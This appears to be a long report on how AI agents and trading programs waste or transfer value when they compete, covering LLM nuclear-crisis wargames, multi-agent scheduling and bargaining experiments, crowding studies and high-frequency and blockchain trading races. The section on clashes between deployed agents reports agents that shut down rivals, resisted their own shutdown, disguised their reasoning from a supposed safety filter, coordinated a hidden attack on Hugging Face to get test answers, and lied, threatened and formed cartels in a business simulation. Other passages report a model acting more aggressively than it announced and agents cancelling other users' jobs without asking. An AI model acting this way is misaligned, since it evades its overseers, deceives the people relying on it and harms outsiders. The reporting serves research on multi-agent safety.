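Fighting also wore down both armies. When both sides used nuclear weapons on the battlefield, each lost roughly 23% of its conventional forces per turn, which would leave less than half after three turns. Neither these losses nor civilian deaths counted towards victory, so a leader who won this way got the same result as one who won without fighting.

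The territory score therefore cannot measure how much a crisis destroyed, but the leaders' choices give some idea. At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times random accidents built into the simulation turned less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into a full attack. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other stepped down only 25% of the time. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, but no model ever chose one, even when losing.

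The rules pushed the models toward destruction, so this result is not strong evidence that language models prefer it to settlement. Conceding gave up territory, escalating won it, and damage to either side did not affect the result. Leaders were also told that backing down would lose them their allies or encourage new challenges. They could propose a ceasefire, but the two sides had no procedure for negotiating a binding division of the territory. The simulation shows how these models acted when only winning counted, but it did not test whether they would refuse a settlement that was better for both sides.

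Deadlines strengthened the incentive. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In one scenario, the side holding more territory after 15 turns would receive an entire mineral concession and the other side nothing. A leader who is behind on the last turn faces no later consequences, so even a reckless attack can improve its chances. An AI agent could face the same incentive if its principal rewards it only for completing a task by a certain time.

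Payne responds to the worry about framing by noting that the models behaved very differently under the same rules. In a crisis about the loyalty of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, and neither went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons, even though one was slowly losing territory. When Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini played the same scenario, they escalated as far as strategic nuclear threats, and the game ended after 16 turns. The rules therefore do not fully explain the models' behavior, but with only 21 games across seven scenarios, many comparisons between models rest on one or two games.

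The leaders' announcements did little to prevent escalation. Claude Sonnet 4's mild actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once it reached the middle of the scale, where actions start to involve nuclear weapons, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than announced. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust. Its reputation for honesty made the later deception more effective, so it did not help the two sides avoid a damaging fight.

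### Clashes between deployed agents

Evidence from outside such experiments is scarce. Anthropic says that something it saw in deployment inspired the test with three languages, but it does not describe the case. Two months earlier, the company had described a likely candidate in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and the general-release version, Fable 5. Automated monitoring of Anthropic's internal traffic found Mythos 5 agents that were meant to solve maths problems independently. A fault in the set-up sometimes started several of them in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests to a service.

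Many of these agents shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down. They gave their programs misleading names, launched decoys and wrote scripts that removed duplicates. Some also began to disguise the wording of their reasoning because they wrongly believed a safety filter was reading it and stopping their programs.

Unlike the three programmers, these agents had compatible goals, since one agent's solution to a maths problem did not prevent another from finding its own. They had to share only the files, the tools and the request limit, so they could gain little at each other's expense, and much of the fight's effect was loss. Giving each agent a separate directory would have removed most of the cause of the fight.

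Anthropic calls such clashes "very rare" and observed only this one. It ranks them below other kinds of misconduct that each appeared in less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, which included test runs as well as ordinary work. But most of those responses presumably came from agents that had no rival in their workspace, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents that share a workspace will clash.

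The experiment with three languages can't provide the missing rate either, because the researchers made the goals incompatible and gave the agents the full administrative rights they needed to lock each other out. The 98% truce rate for Mythos 5 applies only to clashes that have already begun under those conditions. It also comes from copies of one model, which may understand and forgive each other more easily than agents from different companies would. A Mythos 5 agent that offers a truce might lose to a rival that never accepts one.

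Some of the best-known recent incidents with several agents involved too much cooperation rather than conflict. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written by Anderson for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how OpenAI agents set up a hidden message board during an evaluation and used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they wanted the answers to their test. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs that were supposed to be independent. In both cases, the harm or the risk of it fell on outsiders.

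Anderson suspects that training helps to determine which problem appears. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. Competitive training might instead make conflict more common. After Anthropic trained Claude models to do business tasks and resist hostile agents, they began to lie, threaten rivals, form illegal cartels and refuse refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. When the company left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. But an agent that isn't trained to resist hostile agents may be too trusting, and its principal may then lose to other parties the value that a more combative agent would have wasted on fighting.

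## How much is lost when each user has a separate agent?

Most users who share a budget or a calendar are in a milder conflict than the three agents that fought over one server. Together, the users want more than is available, but they could reach a reasonable compromise. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured how much value separate agents lose in such cases. They gave the same tasks to teams of agents, one per user, and to a single coordinator agent that served all the users. Their tests covered five models and 77 scenarios in four settings, usually with 20 runs per scenario.

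### One agent for everyone as a yardstick

The coordinator is a useful baseline for measuring loss because it faces the same shortage as the team. If a budget covers only a third of the work, some users will go without no matter who manages it. But if a team achieves less than the coordinator with the same budget, the difference was lost by dividing the work between agents.

The table shows how much of the best achievable result two Claude models reached in three of the settings. The separate agents could send each other messages.

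| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

With the computing budget, even a single Opus 5 agent missed 36% of the possible value, so that loss has nothing to do with conflict between users. Giving each user a separate agent lost another 34%. When the agents could not send messages, Opus 5 teams reached 7% of the possible value and Sonnet 5 teams reached 2%.

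In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and bookings, and one user made a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. This result is harder to interpret, because the score covers only that user's request. If a traveller offers to pay more than an equal share and the agents ignore the offer, that traveller saves money and the others pay more. Some of the gap may therefore be a transfer between users.

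### Why the teams lost value

One of the budget scenarios shows how a group can lose nearly everything without anyone fighting. Four researchers had 92 overnight jobs that needed 288 million tokens, the units of text by which AI providers measure use, but they shared a budget of 100 million. All the jobs started automatically. If nobody had stepped in, they would have used up the budget in a little over five hours, when jobs that needed fifteen hours were about a third done. Hardly anything would have finished, so no researcher would have gained from the others' losses. The budget could instead have covered all 40 jobs that one researcher needed for a review on Monday and five of the ten that another wanted for a paper. That plan would have dropped some routine checks and a project that could wait until Friday.

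At least one agent needed to cancel jobs early, but most agents in larger teams did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Paliskara and colleagues linked larger teams' lower scores to this inaction, late starts and especially spending on jobs that never finished.

Some agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. The GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because cancelling an unimportant job frees tokens for a more important one. This transfers value to another user and raises the total, but the user who loses the job is still worse off. The link between interference and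 higher scores is only a correlation, and the researchers relied on another AI model to judge whether the job's owner had agreed.

In the software setting, four users each wanted a fix included in a release, but the shared test machines could not check all four in time. In one scenario, the fixes needed 130 minutes of testing and only 105 were available, so the best plan was to drop the least important fix. Among pairs of fixes that a team included, the more important one went first only 19–49% of the time, which is no better than a random order. The coordinators put the more important fix first in 97–100% of pairs.

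The clinic agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. When the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded with 57% of patients, compared with 93% for the coordinator. When each patient explained everything in one call, the figures were 93% and 97%. Opus 5, by contrast, often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In 80% of the cases where facts were scattered and Opus 5 failed to book an appointment in time, some agent had all the facts by the end. Opus 5 teams also did better without messages (81% against 69.5% in comparable runs).

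The personal assistants also had trouble with the timing of messages. The agent that placed the final order was nearly always sent the special request, but it received the request before ordering in only 47–67% of runs.

### Instructions that let teams overtake the coordinator

Teams improved when the researchers gave them better instructions. In the clinic, they told every agent not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, compared with 84% and 74% for the coordinators.

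For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. This raised scores by 13 to 57 percentage points. Leads that were also told to rank jobs strictly by value outperformed the coordinator in teams of four and eight. But the comparison favours the leads, because they were told to put the budget "where it does the most good per token", while the coordinator was told "Do your best for everyone". A coordinator that tries to be fair may give some of the budget to users whose work counts for less, and so score lower without wasting anything.

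A lead alone was not enough in the software setting. In the hardest scenario, the coordinators achieved 79% of the possible value, while Opus 5 teams achieved 65% and Sonnet 5 teams 55%. Adding a lead without guidance lowered the teams' scores to 38% and 44%. Giving everyone the release manager's order of priority, and having the lead immediately drop the last fix in that order, raised the scores to 95% and 96%.

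The best remedy for the personal assistants was a technical rule that blocked the final order until the agent had read its messages. When the researchers reran failed attempts with this rule, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule.

### How much of the possible gain do bargainers reach?

Agents that trade with each other have more directly opposed interests than agents that share a calendar. Economists call the total gain from a trade its surplus. If the owner of a blue chip values it at $0.20 and a buyer values it at $0.90, a sale creates a surplus of $0.70. The price only determines how they divide the $0.70, so a bad price for one of them transfers value to the other. The $0.70 is lost only if the sale doesn't happen.

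In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a game in which three players trade coloured chips. Green chips are worth $0.50 each to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00. The players take turns making offers, nine in total. The researchers recruited 216 people to play in groups of three, then had groups of AI agents play from the same starting positions.

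With three colours, people achieved 59% of the best possible surplus and GPT-4o 62%. Across all versions of the game, Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42–45%. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents. A program written for this game did best, with 74–80%. It updated its estimate of the other players' values after each response. Even this program should fall short of 100%, because the best possible surplus is calculated as if everyone knew everyone else's values.

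The program also bargained hardest, asking for more chips than it offered, and the other players often refused. GPT-4o tended to offer more chips than it asked for and often made early trades that left it unable to accept better ones later. Tough bargaining did not prevent large total gains in this game, where a refused offer took only one turn and revealed something about the other players' values.

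In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a similar game with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made the move itself. In earlier games without AI, people had achieved 53.7% of the possible surplus, while simulated groups made up entirely of the new agents achieved 59.5%. People's results rose by about 8 percentage points with access to the delegate, about 3 with the coach and less than 1 with the adviser, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

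Zhu and colleagues report that players who did not use the delegate also gained more when others did, so the gain from delegates does not seem to have come at other players' expense. Yet only 19% of participants preferred the delegate, while 44% preferred the adviser, whose suggestions they often changed or ignored.

Newer models lose much less in a different bargaining task. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated how much the buyer would order and what to pay, and the buyer knew more about demand. The models agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus before subtracting the cost of delay. The share was 98.9% for the strongest models and 91.0% for the weakest group.

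The models took about three rounds to agree, whereas the theory predicts 1.25. The game's penalty for delay used up another 21–34% of the possible surplus. Liang and Xu treat this penalty as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses from delay. Two agents that exchange three offers within a minute may lose almost nothing, but the loss would be large if goods were spoiling or a production line were idle.

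### When one side has the better negotiator

A user with a weaker agent can lose money to the other side, miss trades that would have helped both, or both. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides good evidence of the first. Claude agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees in four parallel markets. In two of these, some users had Claude Opus 4.5 and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, the same person bought the same broken bicycle for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The $27 difference was entirely a transfer between the two people.

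Users with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Haiku users may have missed worthwhile trades, or other people may have made those trades instead. Items offered by Opus were only about seven percentage points more likely to sell, a difference that could be due to chance, so the evidence of a loss is weaker than the evidence of a transfer. Users did not notice either effect, rating Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant a fair deal.

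Many tests of bargaining skill measure only the transfer. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), for example, treats haggling over consumer prices as zero-sum and finds that larger models get better prices as both buyers and sellers. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) instead separately scores how often an agent reaches a deal when one is possible and how good the terms are.

A seller that bargains hard can get better prices but complete fewer deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro took 72.6% of the surplus in the sales it completed, but it completed only 91.7% of worthwhile sales, the lowest rate of any seller. OpenAI's o3 completed 95.6%. If each worthwhile sale had a surplus of 100 credits, Gemini would average about 67 credits per attempt and the buyer 25, with the other 8 lost to failed deals.

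When Liang and Xu replaced the buyer's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini and kept the seller on GPT-5.2, the buyer's share of the surplus fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. If the total surplus stayed at 100 credits, this would transfer 2.7 credits from the buyer's principal to the seller's. But even a small fall in the total could matter more. If the weaker buyer also reduced the surplus from 99 credits to 95, for example, the buyer would get about 33.4 credits instead of 37.5, while the seller would still get about 61.5. Almost all of the 4.1 credits lost by the buyer's principal would then be destroyed rather than transferred.

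A more capable model does not always get the larger share. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' models. The division depended most on how patient each agent was instructed to be, which a principal can easily change.

The weakest group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. A user can prevent this with a simple automatic check that each contract is profitable.

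### When similar agents crowd into one place

Agents can also waste a shared resource by all making the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly chose between two identical roads. The journey takes 60 minutes if they split evenly and almost 100 if nearly all choose the same road. When a daily message named the previous day's less crowded road, the average journey took 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers might follow this tip, the average rose to 95.

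About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, and many explained that they expected others to switch. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, so self-interest does not explain why they stayed.

The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning. Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes with the warning.

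When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. The people averaged about 44 minutes and the agents 80. Compared with an even split, the agents together spent about 303 extra minutes per round, while the people together saved about 83. Roughly a quarter of the agents' loss was therefore a transfer to the people, and the rest benefited no one.

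The same researchers found a similar problem with computer servers in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Nine agents had one job each and one round left to finish it. Server A could take six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish at most eight. After seeing proof that server A had recovered from a failure, agents running on four of the five models sent nearly every job there. They finished about six jobs and left server B almost idle. Agents running on the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to B and finished about five. If each agent had chosen A with 74% probability, the group would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

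One user had to miss out in any case, but the other two or three unfinished jobs were a loss.

Giving each agent a different number, with no instruction about what to do with it, raised the average number of jobs finished from 6.00 to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini. The numbers gave otherwise identical agents a reason to choose differently. When all the agents in a group saw the same number, Sol averaged only 5.12 jobs. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and always chose A.

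Crowding onto one server does no harm if that server can finish all the jobs in the rounds left. Suppose there are *n* jobs and *h* rounds left, and the two servers can take *a* and *b* jobs per round. If every agent chooses the first server, the number of jobs needlessly left unfinished is min(*n*, *h*(*a* + *b*)) − min(*n*, *ha*). If the servers can take six and two jobs per round, then with nine jobs and one round left, this is 8 − 6 = 2. With six jobs and one round, or nine jobs and two rounds, it is zero.

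### Does sophistication help?

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven very small language models repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve between one and six of them. It finds that whether more sophisticated agents get worse collective outcomes depends on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. "More sophisticated" here means that the agents use different models, learn from results and, in one version, form groups, not that the models are smarter.

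When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, the simplest population overloaded it least. Its agents were identical and made requests at random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. When the resource could serve more than about 60% of the agents, the more sophisticated populations almost never overloaded it. In the version with groups, the agents usually split into two opposed groups of three and one loner. Three agents that make requests together overload a resource with two places but fit easily into one with five. Johnson therefore suggests simple, identical software for seven electric cars that share two chargers, and diverse agents that learn if there are five chargers.

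The comparison favours the simple agents because the experimenter matched their request rate to the capacity, which the other agents did not know. Johnson also reports that some agents profited while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, certain agents won 84% of rounds even though the resource was overloaded in 91.5%. But the rules also counted staying away from an overloaded resource as a win, so most of these wins transferred nothing from one agent to another.

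In a companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested commercial models in groups of three or four. Larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%. Random requests at the right rate would have overloaded it in only about 26–31%. The study did not fully control for other differences between the runs, and newer models may behave differently.

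### Opposed interests or poor coordination?

When agents share a resource, most of the measured loss seems to come from poor coordination. On the roads and servers, agents in the crowd could have done better for themselves by choosing differently, so opposed interests cannot explain the waste. In the clinic, instructions that favoured no user cut Opus 5's shortfall from about 30 percentage points to 5, so opposed interests could account for at most about a sixth of the original shortfall.

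The division is less clear for the computing budget and the software release. The most successful instructions there improved coordination, but they also told some agents to give way, which removed part of the conflict between users. An agent loyal only to its own user might refuse such instructions. Contracts that compensate the users who give way could make them easier to accept.

In bargaining, opposed interests probably cause more of the loss, because each side can gain by holding out for a better price. But the strongest models in Liang and Xu's experiment lost only about 1% of the possible surplus, not counting losses from delay, while the division between buyer and seller varied by tens of percentage points. When capable agents bargain and delay wastes little, their conflict therefore mostly affects who gets the gains.

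## What do speed races between trading programs cost?

Two bargaining agents may lose almost nothing by waiting, but when the first to act takes the whole prize, a program that is a millionth of a second late can get nothing. Firms in financial markets therefore spend heavily on speed. Most of the programs in these races are much simpler than today's AI agents. They follow fixed rules about when to buy, sell or cancel, and they don't negotiate. But exchanges and blockchains record what they do, including their failed attempts, so researchers can measure their rivalry on a larger scale than in any experiment with AI agents.

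### A race to trade on an outdated price

Some trading firms earn money by always offering to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap, called the spread, is what investors pay to trade immediately.

Suppose such a firm has offered to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00 each.

1. A related price jumps in another city, for example the price of a contract tied to the whole stock market. Anyone watching can tell that the share is now worth £10.02.
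2. The firm's program sends a message to cancel the offer.
3. Other firms' programs send orders to buy at the old price.
4. The exchange deals with the messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.
5. If the cancellation arrives first, no trade takes place. If a buyer's order arrives first, the buyer gets shares worth £10,020 for £10,000, and all the later messages fail.

The buyer gains £20 and the firm loses £20, so the trade itself is a pure transfer. Nobody had secret information. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, attribute the firm's loss to the exchange's rule of processing messages one at a time. Even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and had identical equipment, the exchange would still process one message first, and its sender would win.

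Firms that post offers know they will lose some of these races, so they widen their spreads to cover the losses, which raises trading costs for investors who never race.

### Why every firm pays for speed

Suppose two firms, A and B, compete for the 100 credits a year that can be made by trading on outdated prices. A faster connection costs 30 credits a year. If the firms are equally fast, they share the 100 credits; otherwise the faster firm takes them all. The table lists firm A's yearly profit first, then firm B's.

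| | B stays slow | B upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| A stays slow | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
| A upgrades | 70, 0 | 20, 20 |

Each firm does better by upgrading, whatever the other does. When both upgrade, neither is ahead, and each makes 20 credits instead of 50. An earlier draft of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* therefore describes the race as "a prisoner's dilemma built directly into the market design".

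The race continues because firms face the same choice with each improvement in technology. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), a survey of how economists redesign markets, more competition raised the speed a firm needed to profit from outdated prices but did not eliminate those profits. Similarly, when effort becomes cheaper in Tullock's contest, rivals just make more of it. Within about a decade, trading firms went from measuring their races in thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths. They have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and rooftop space next to exchanges.

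### Counting the losers

A race occurs when several firms respond to the same price at almost the same moment and some of them fail. Ordinary market data cover only the trades and cancellations that succeed, so they don't show who lost. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, instead used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which they obtained through a legal request. The records covered 350 large British companies over 43 trading days in 2015 and contained 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to orders and cancellations that had arrived too late.

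Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about one race per minute, and races accounted for about 22% of trading volume. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the first losing one but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. But there were around 71,000 races a day, according to NBER's summary of the study, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021). The total prize was therefore roughly £140,000 a day for these shares on a single exchange.

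Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill express the cost to investors as a tax. Race profits equalled 0.42 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) of the value of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of the value of trading outside races. That is about £5 on a £100,000 trade. If share markets elsewhere resemble London's, race profits worldwide are about $5 billion a year.

Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the recorded losses. They took about 80% of the outdated offers traded in the races but had posted only about 42% of them. The races therefore moved money, on balance, from other firms to these six.

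### How much of the $5 billion is a loss?

The $5 billion measures how much firms win in these races, not how much value the races destroy. Nearly all of it would be a transfer if firms spent nothing on speed. The loss consists of the resources firms use to become faster and the gains investors miss when wider spreads deter them from trading.

In theory, spending on speed could be large. Six equal rivals in Tullock's contest would together spend five-sixths of the prize's value, or about $4.2 billion, trying to win it. In an all-pay auction, where the fastest always wins, they would spend its full value. The tiny winning margins suggest that the leading firms are closely matched, which tends to increase spending. But real firms differ in skill and equipment, and some may keep a good part of what they win.

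Capponi and Zhu (2025) point out in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* that trading firms keep their spending on speed private, so nobody outside the firms can check how much the races cost. Part of that spending is a transfer. Many exchanges own or control the data centres where trading firms place their computers, so any rent above the cost of the space and electricity is profit for the exchange. The spending on engineers, cables and specialised chips is a real loss, because those resources could have been put to better use than making a price react a few microseconds sooner.

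The other part of the loss is probably smaller. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would make trading 17% cheaper for investors, measured by the spread. Most of that saving would be money that now goes to the racing firms and the people they pay. Any further gain to investors would come only from trades they now avoid. A tax of half a basis point mainly deters trades that were barely worth making, so little is lost when one of them does not happen.

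### Programs that made trading cheaper

The same technology has saved investors money. On the New York Stock Exchange, market makers called specialists used to update the best price quotes by hand. In early 2003 the exchange began to automate these quotes, gradually adding more shares. During the rollout, trading programs got faster information about the automated shares than about the rest. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld used this difference in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* to separate the effect of the programs from other changes in the market. Spreads narrowed, especially for large companies, and firms that posted offers lost less to better-informed traders.

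This is consistent with the London results. Programs narrow the spread because they can post and update offers more cheaply than people can, and the races between them widen it by a smaller amount. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. Investors may therefore have received most of the benefit of automation before the most extreme spending on speed began.

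### Hundreds of attempts for one trade

On some blockchains, trading programs compete by sending more messages instead of faster ones. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep and check. Ethereum and similar blockchains also run programs, including automatic exchanges where people swap digital tokens. These networks measure the computing each transaction needs in units called gas, and users pay a fee for it.

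If a token is cheaper on one of these exchanges than on another, a bot can buy it on the first and sell it on the second in a single transaction. On Ethereum, bots can see many transactions before they take effect, so they usually find a profitable trade before submitting it. Base and Optimism, two cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, keep pending transactions private and complete a new batch every two seconds. By the time a bot can read the latest prices, a rival has usually taken the opportunity. The bot therefore sends a transaction that looks up prices while it runs, trades if it finds a profit, and otherwise stops.

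Making many failed attempts for each successful trade makes sense only because fees are so low. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, an article by a company that develops auctions for this kind of trading, describes a trade on Base that earned $0.12 and cost $0.02 in fees. The same bot made about 350 failed attempts for every success. It used about 132 million units of gas per success, although a simple version of such a trade needs only about 200,000.

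*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) found that 6.3% of the bots' attempts on Base and 12% of those on Optimism led to a trade, compared with 95.8% on Ethereum. The table shows how much of each network's computing the bots used in early 2025 and how much of the fees they paid.

| Network | Measured by | Share of computing | Share of fees |
|---|---|---|---|
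| Base | Solmaz and colleagues | 51% | 23% |
| Base | Flashbots | 56% | 14% |
| Optimism | Solmaz and colleagues | 55% | 17% |
| Optimism | Flashbots | 57% | 9% |

The figures differ partly because Solmaz and colleagues counted everything the arbitrage bots did, including their successful trades, while Flashbots looked for transactions that checked at least four prices and moved no tokens.

Some bots are more wasteful than others. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) sorts the bots on Base by how they found their trades, using data from June 2025 to February 2026. The data cover 21.4 million successful trades and 986 million failed attempts.

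| How the bot finds a trade | Successful trades | Failed attempts | Failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it sends the transaction | 7.7 million | 24 million | 3 |
| Checks one chosen route as the transaction runs | 8.8 million | 28 million | 3 |
| Searches many exchanges as the transaction runs | 4.9 million | 934 million | 192 |

Successful trades of all kinds used only 1.3% of Base's gas, while the failures used 20.9%.

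*There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2026) found that speculative trading of this kind loses money on average once the fees for failed attempts are included, so the bots use up the whole prize competing for it. Apart from the cost of processing the transactions, their fees are a transfer to the network's operator. But every computer that keeps a full copy of the record must also repeat the failed searches, and the bots do not pay for that. Etherscan and other services for looking up transactions announced that they would stop offering free automated access to Base's data because the volume had become too expensive to handle.

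### Does the waste limit growth?

Flashbots argues that this kind of trading has become the main limit on blockchain growth, because bots take up new capacity as fast as engineers can add it. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the computing used on the Base blockchain rose from 15 million to about 26 million units of gas per second, but the amount left for everyone else stayed at about 12 million.

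In *Blockspace Under Pressure*, Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026) built a model to find out whether this would continue. Suppose an opportunity worth *r* appears at a random point among *S* speculative attempts, and the next attempt takes it. The opportunity is equally likely to appear in any of *S* + 1 positions, either just before one of the attempts or after the last one, when no attempt is left to take it. Each attempt wins in one of these positions, so it can expect to earn *r*/(*S* + 1). Bots add attempts until this falls to the fee *f*, which gives *S* = *r*/*f* − 1.

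For a prize of $1 and a fee of 1 cent, that means 99 attempts. If the fee doubles, the number falls to 49. The bots' total spending hardly changes, but what becomes of the money does. Suppose each attempt uses up 0.8 cents' worth of computing:

| Fee per attempt | Attempts | Total fees | Computing used up | Operator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 99 | 99 cents | 79 cents | 20 cents |
| 2 cents | 49 | 98 cents | 39 cents | 59 cents |

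A higher fee therefore turns much of the loss into a transfer to the operator. A charge per request might do the same in Anthropic's experiment, where AI agents sent 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs, if the agents took the charge into account.

The model also explains what Flashbots saw. If a network adds capacity while the number of ordinary users stays the same, fees fall and speculative attempts take a growing share of each extra unit. If the number of users grows along with capacity, the bots' share levels off. On a large network with room for everyone who will pay the minimum fee, that share approaches *v*/(*v* + *g*), where *v* is the value of the trading opportunities that users create with each unit of computing and *g* is the minimum fee per unit. With the model's illustrative values of *v* = 5 and *g* = 20, the share is 20%. Halving the minimum fee would raise it to 33%, but making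 the network ten times larger would hardly change it.

Events on Base since then fit the model better than Flashbots' more pessimistic forecast. Speculative attempts used more than half of Base's gas at their peak in early 2025. In June 2025 Base cut its target for computing per block by 29%. Gas used by speculative attempts fell by 34%, while gas used by everything else fell by 24%. In December 2025 Base introduced a minimum fee, which it then raised in steps. The bots' share of gas fell from 27% to around 10% by late February 2026 and was mostly below 10% from March to June. The share rebounded after two of the fee increases, and changes in the market may explain part of the overall fall.

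The bots' share levels off only if trading opportunities grow no faster than ordinary use. Wang and colleagues found roughly this pattern on Base, but on Arbitrum, another network built on Ethereum, opportunities grew faster than trading volume, so the bots' share could keep rising there unless fees rise too. The model also assumes that anyone can enter and compete away the profits, but Flashbots traced more than 80% of the speculative attempts on Base to two operators.

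Rules that make some bots less competitive without charging more per attempt have a weaker effect. In July 2025 Base began dividing each two-second batch into slices of a fifth of a second. The early slices had little room for transactions that search many exchanges. Wu and Öz report that the share of active bots using such searches fell from 63% to 25% within weeks. But each bot that still used them sent about four times as many attempts, so the total number of failures hardly changed. The attempts did use less computing.

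### Making speed worthless

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose removing the reward for speed instead of taxing the race. In their frequent batch auctions, an exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and executes them together at one price.

In the earlier example, a firm offered 1,000 shares at £10.00 just before their value rose to £10.02. With an auction, the firm will usually have time to cancel its offer. If it doesn't, several programs will want to buy at once. They can win only by offering a higher price, not by being first, so they bid the price up towards £10.02. The firm then keeps most of the £20 it would otherwise have lost to a faster rival.

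With auctions every tenth of a second, a program that is 10 microseconds faster than the others has an advantage only when news arrives in the last 10 microseconds before an auction. That happens for one piece of news in 10,000, so firms have little reason to pay for such a small lead. They also have less reason to widen their spreads, which would let investors keep most of the money that now goes into the race.

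The drawback is that no price can form between auctions. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews evidence that this matters most for smaller companies. When Taiwan's stock exchange switched from frequent batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Continuous trading seems to have increased the total value while transferring part of it to faster traders. Taiwan's auctions had been seconds apart some years earlier, though, so this is weak evidence against holding auctions ten times a second.

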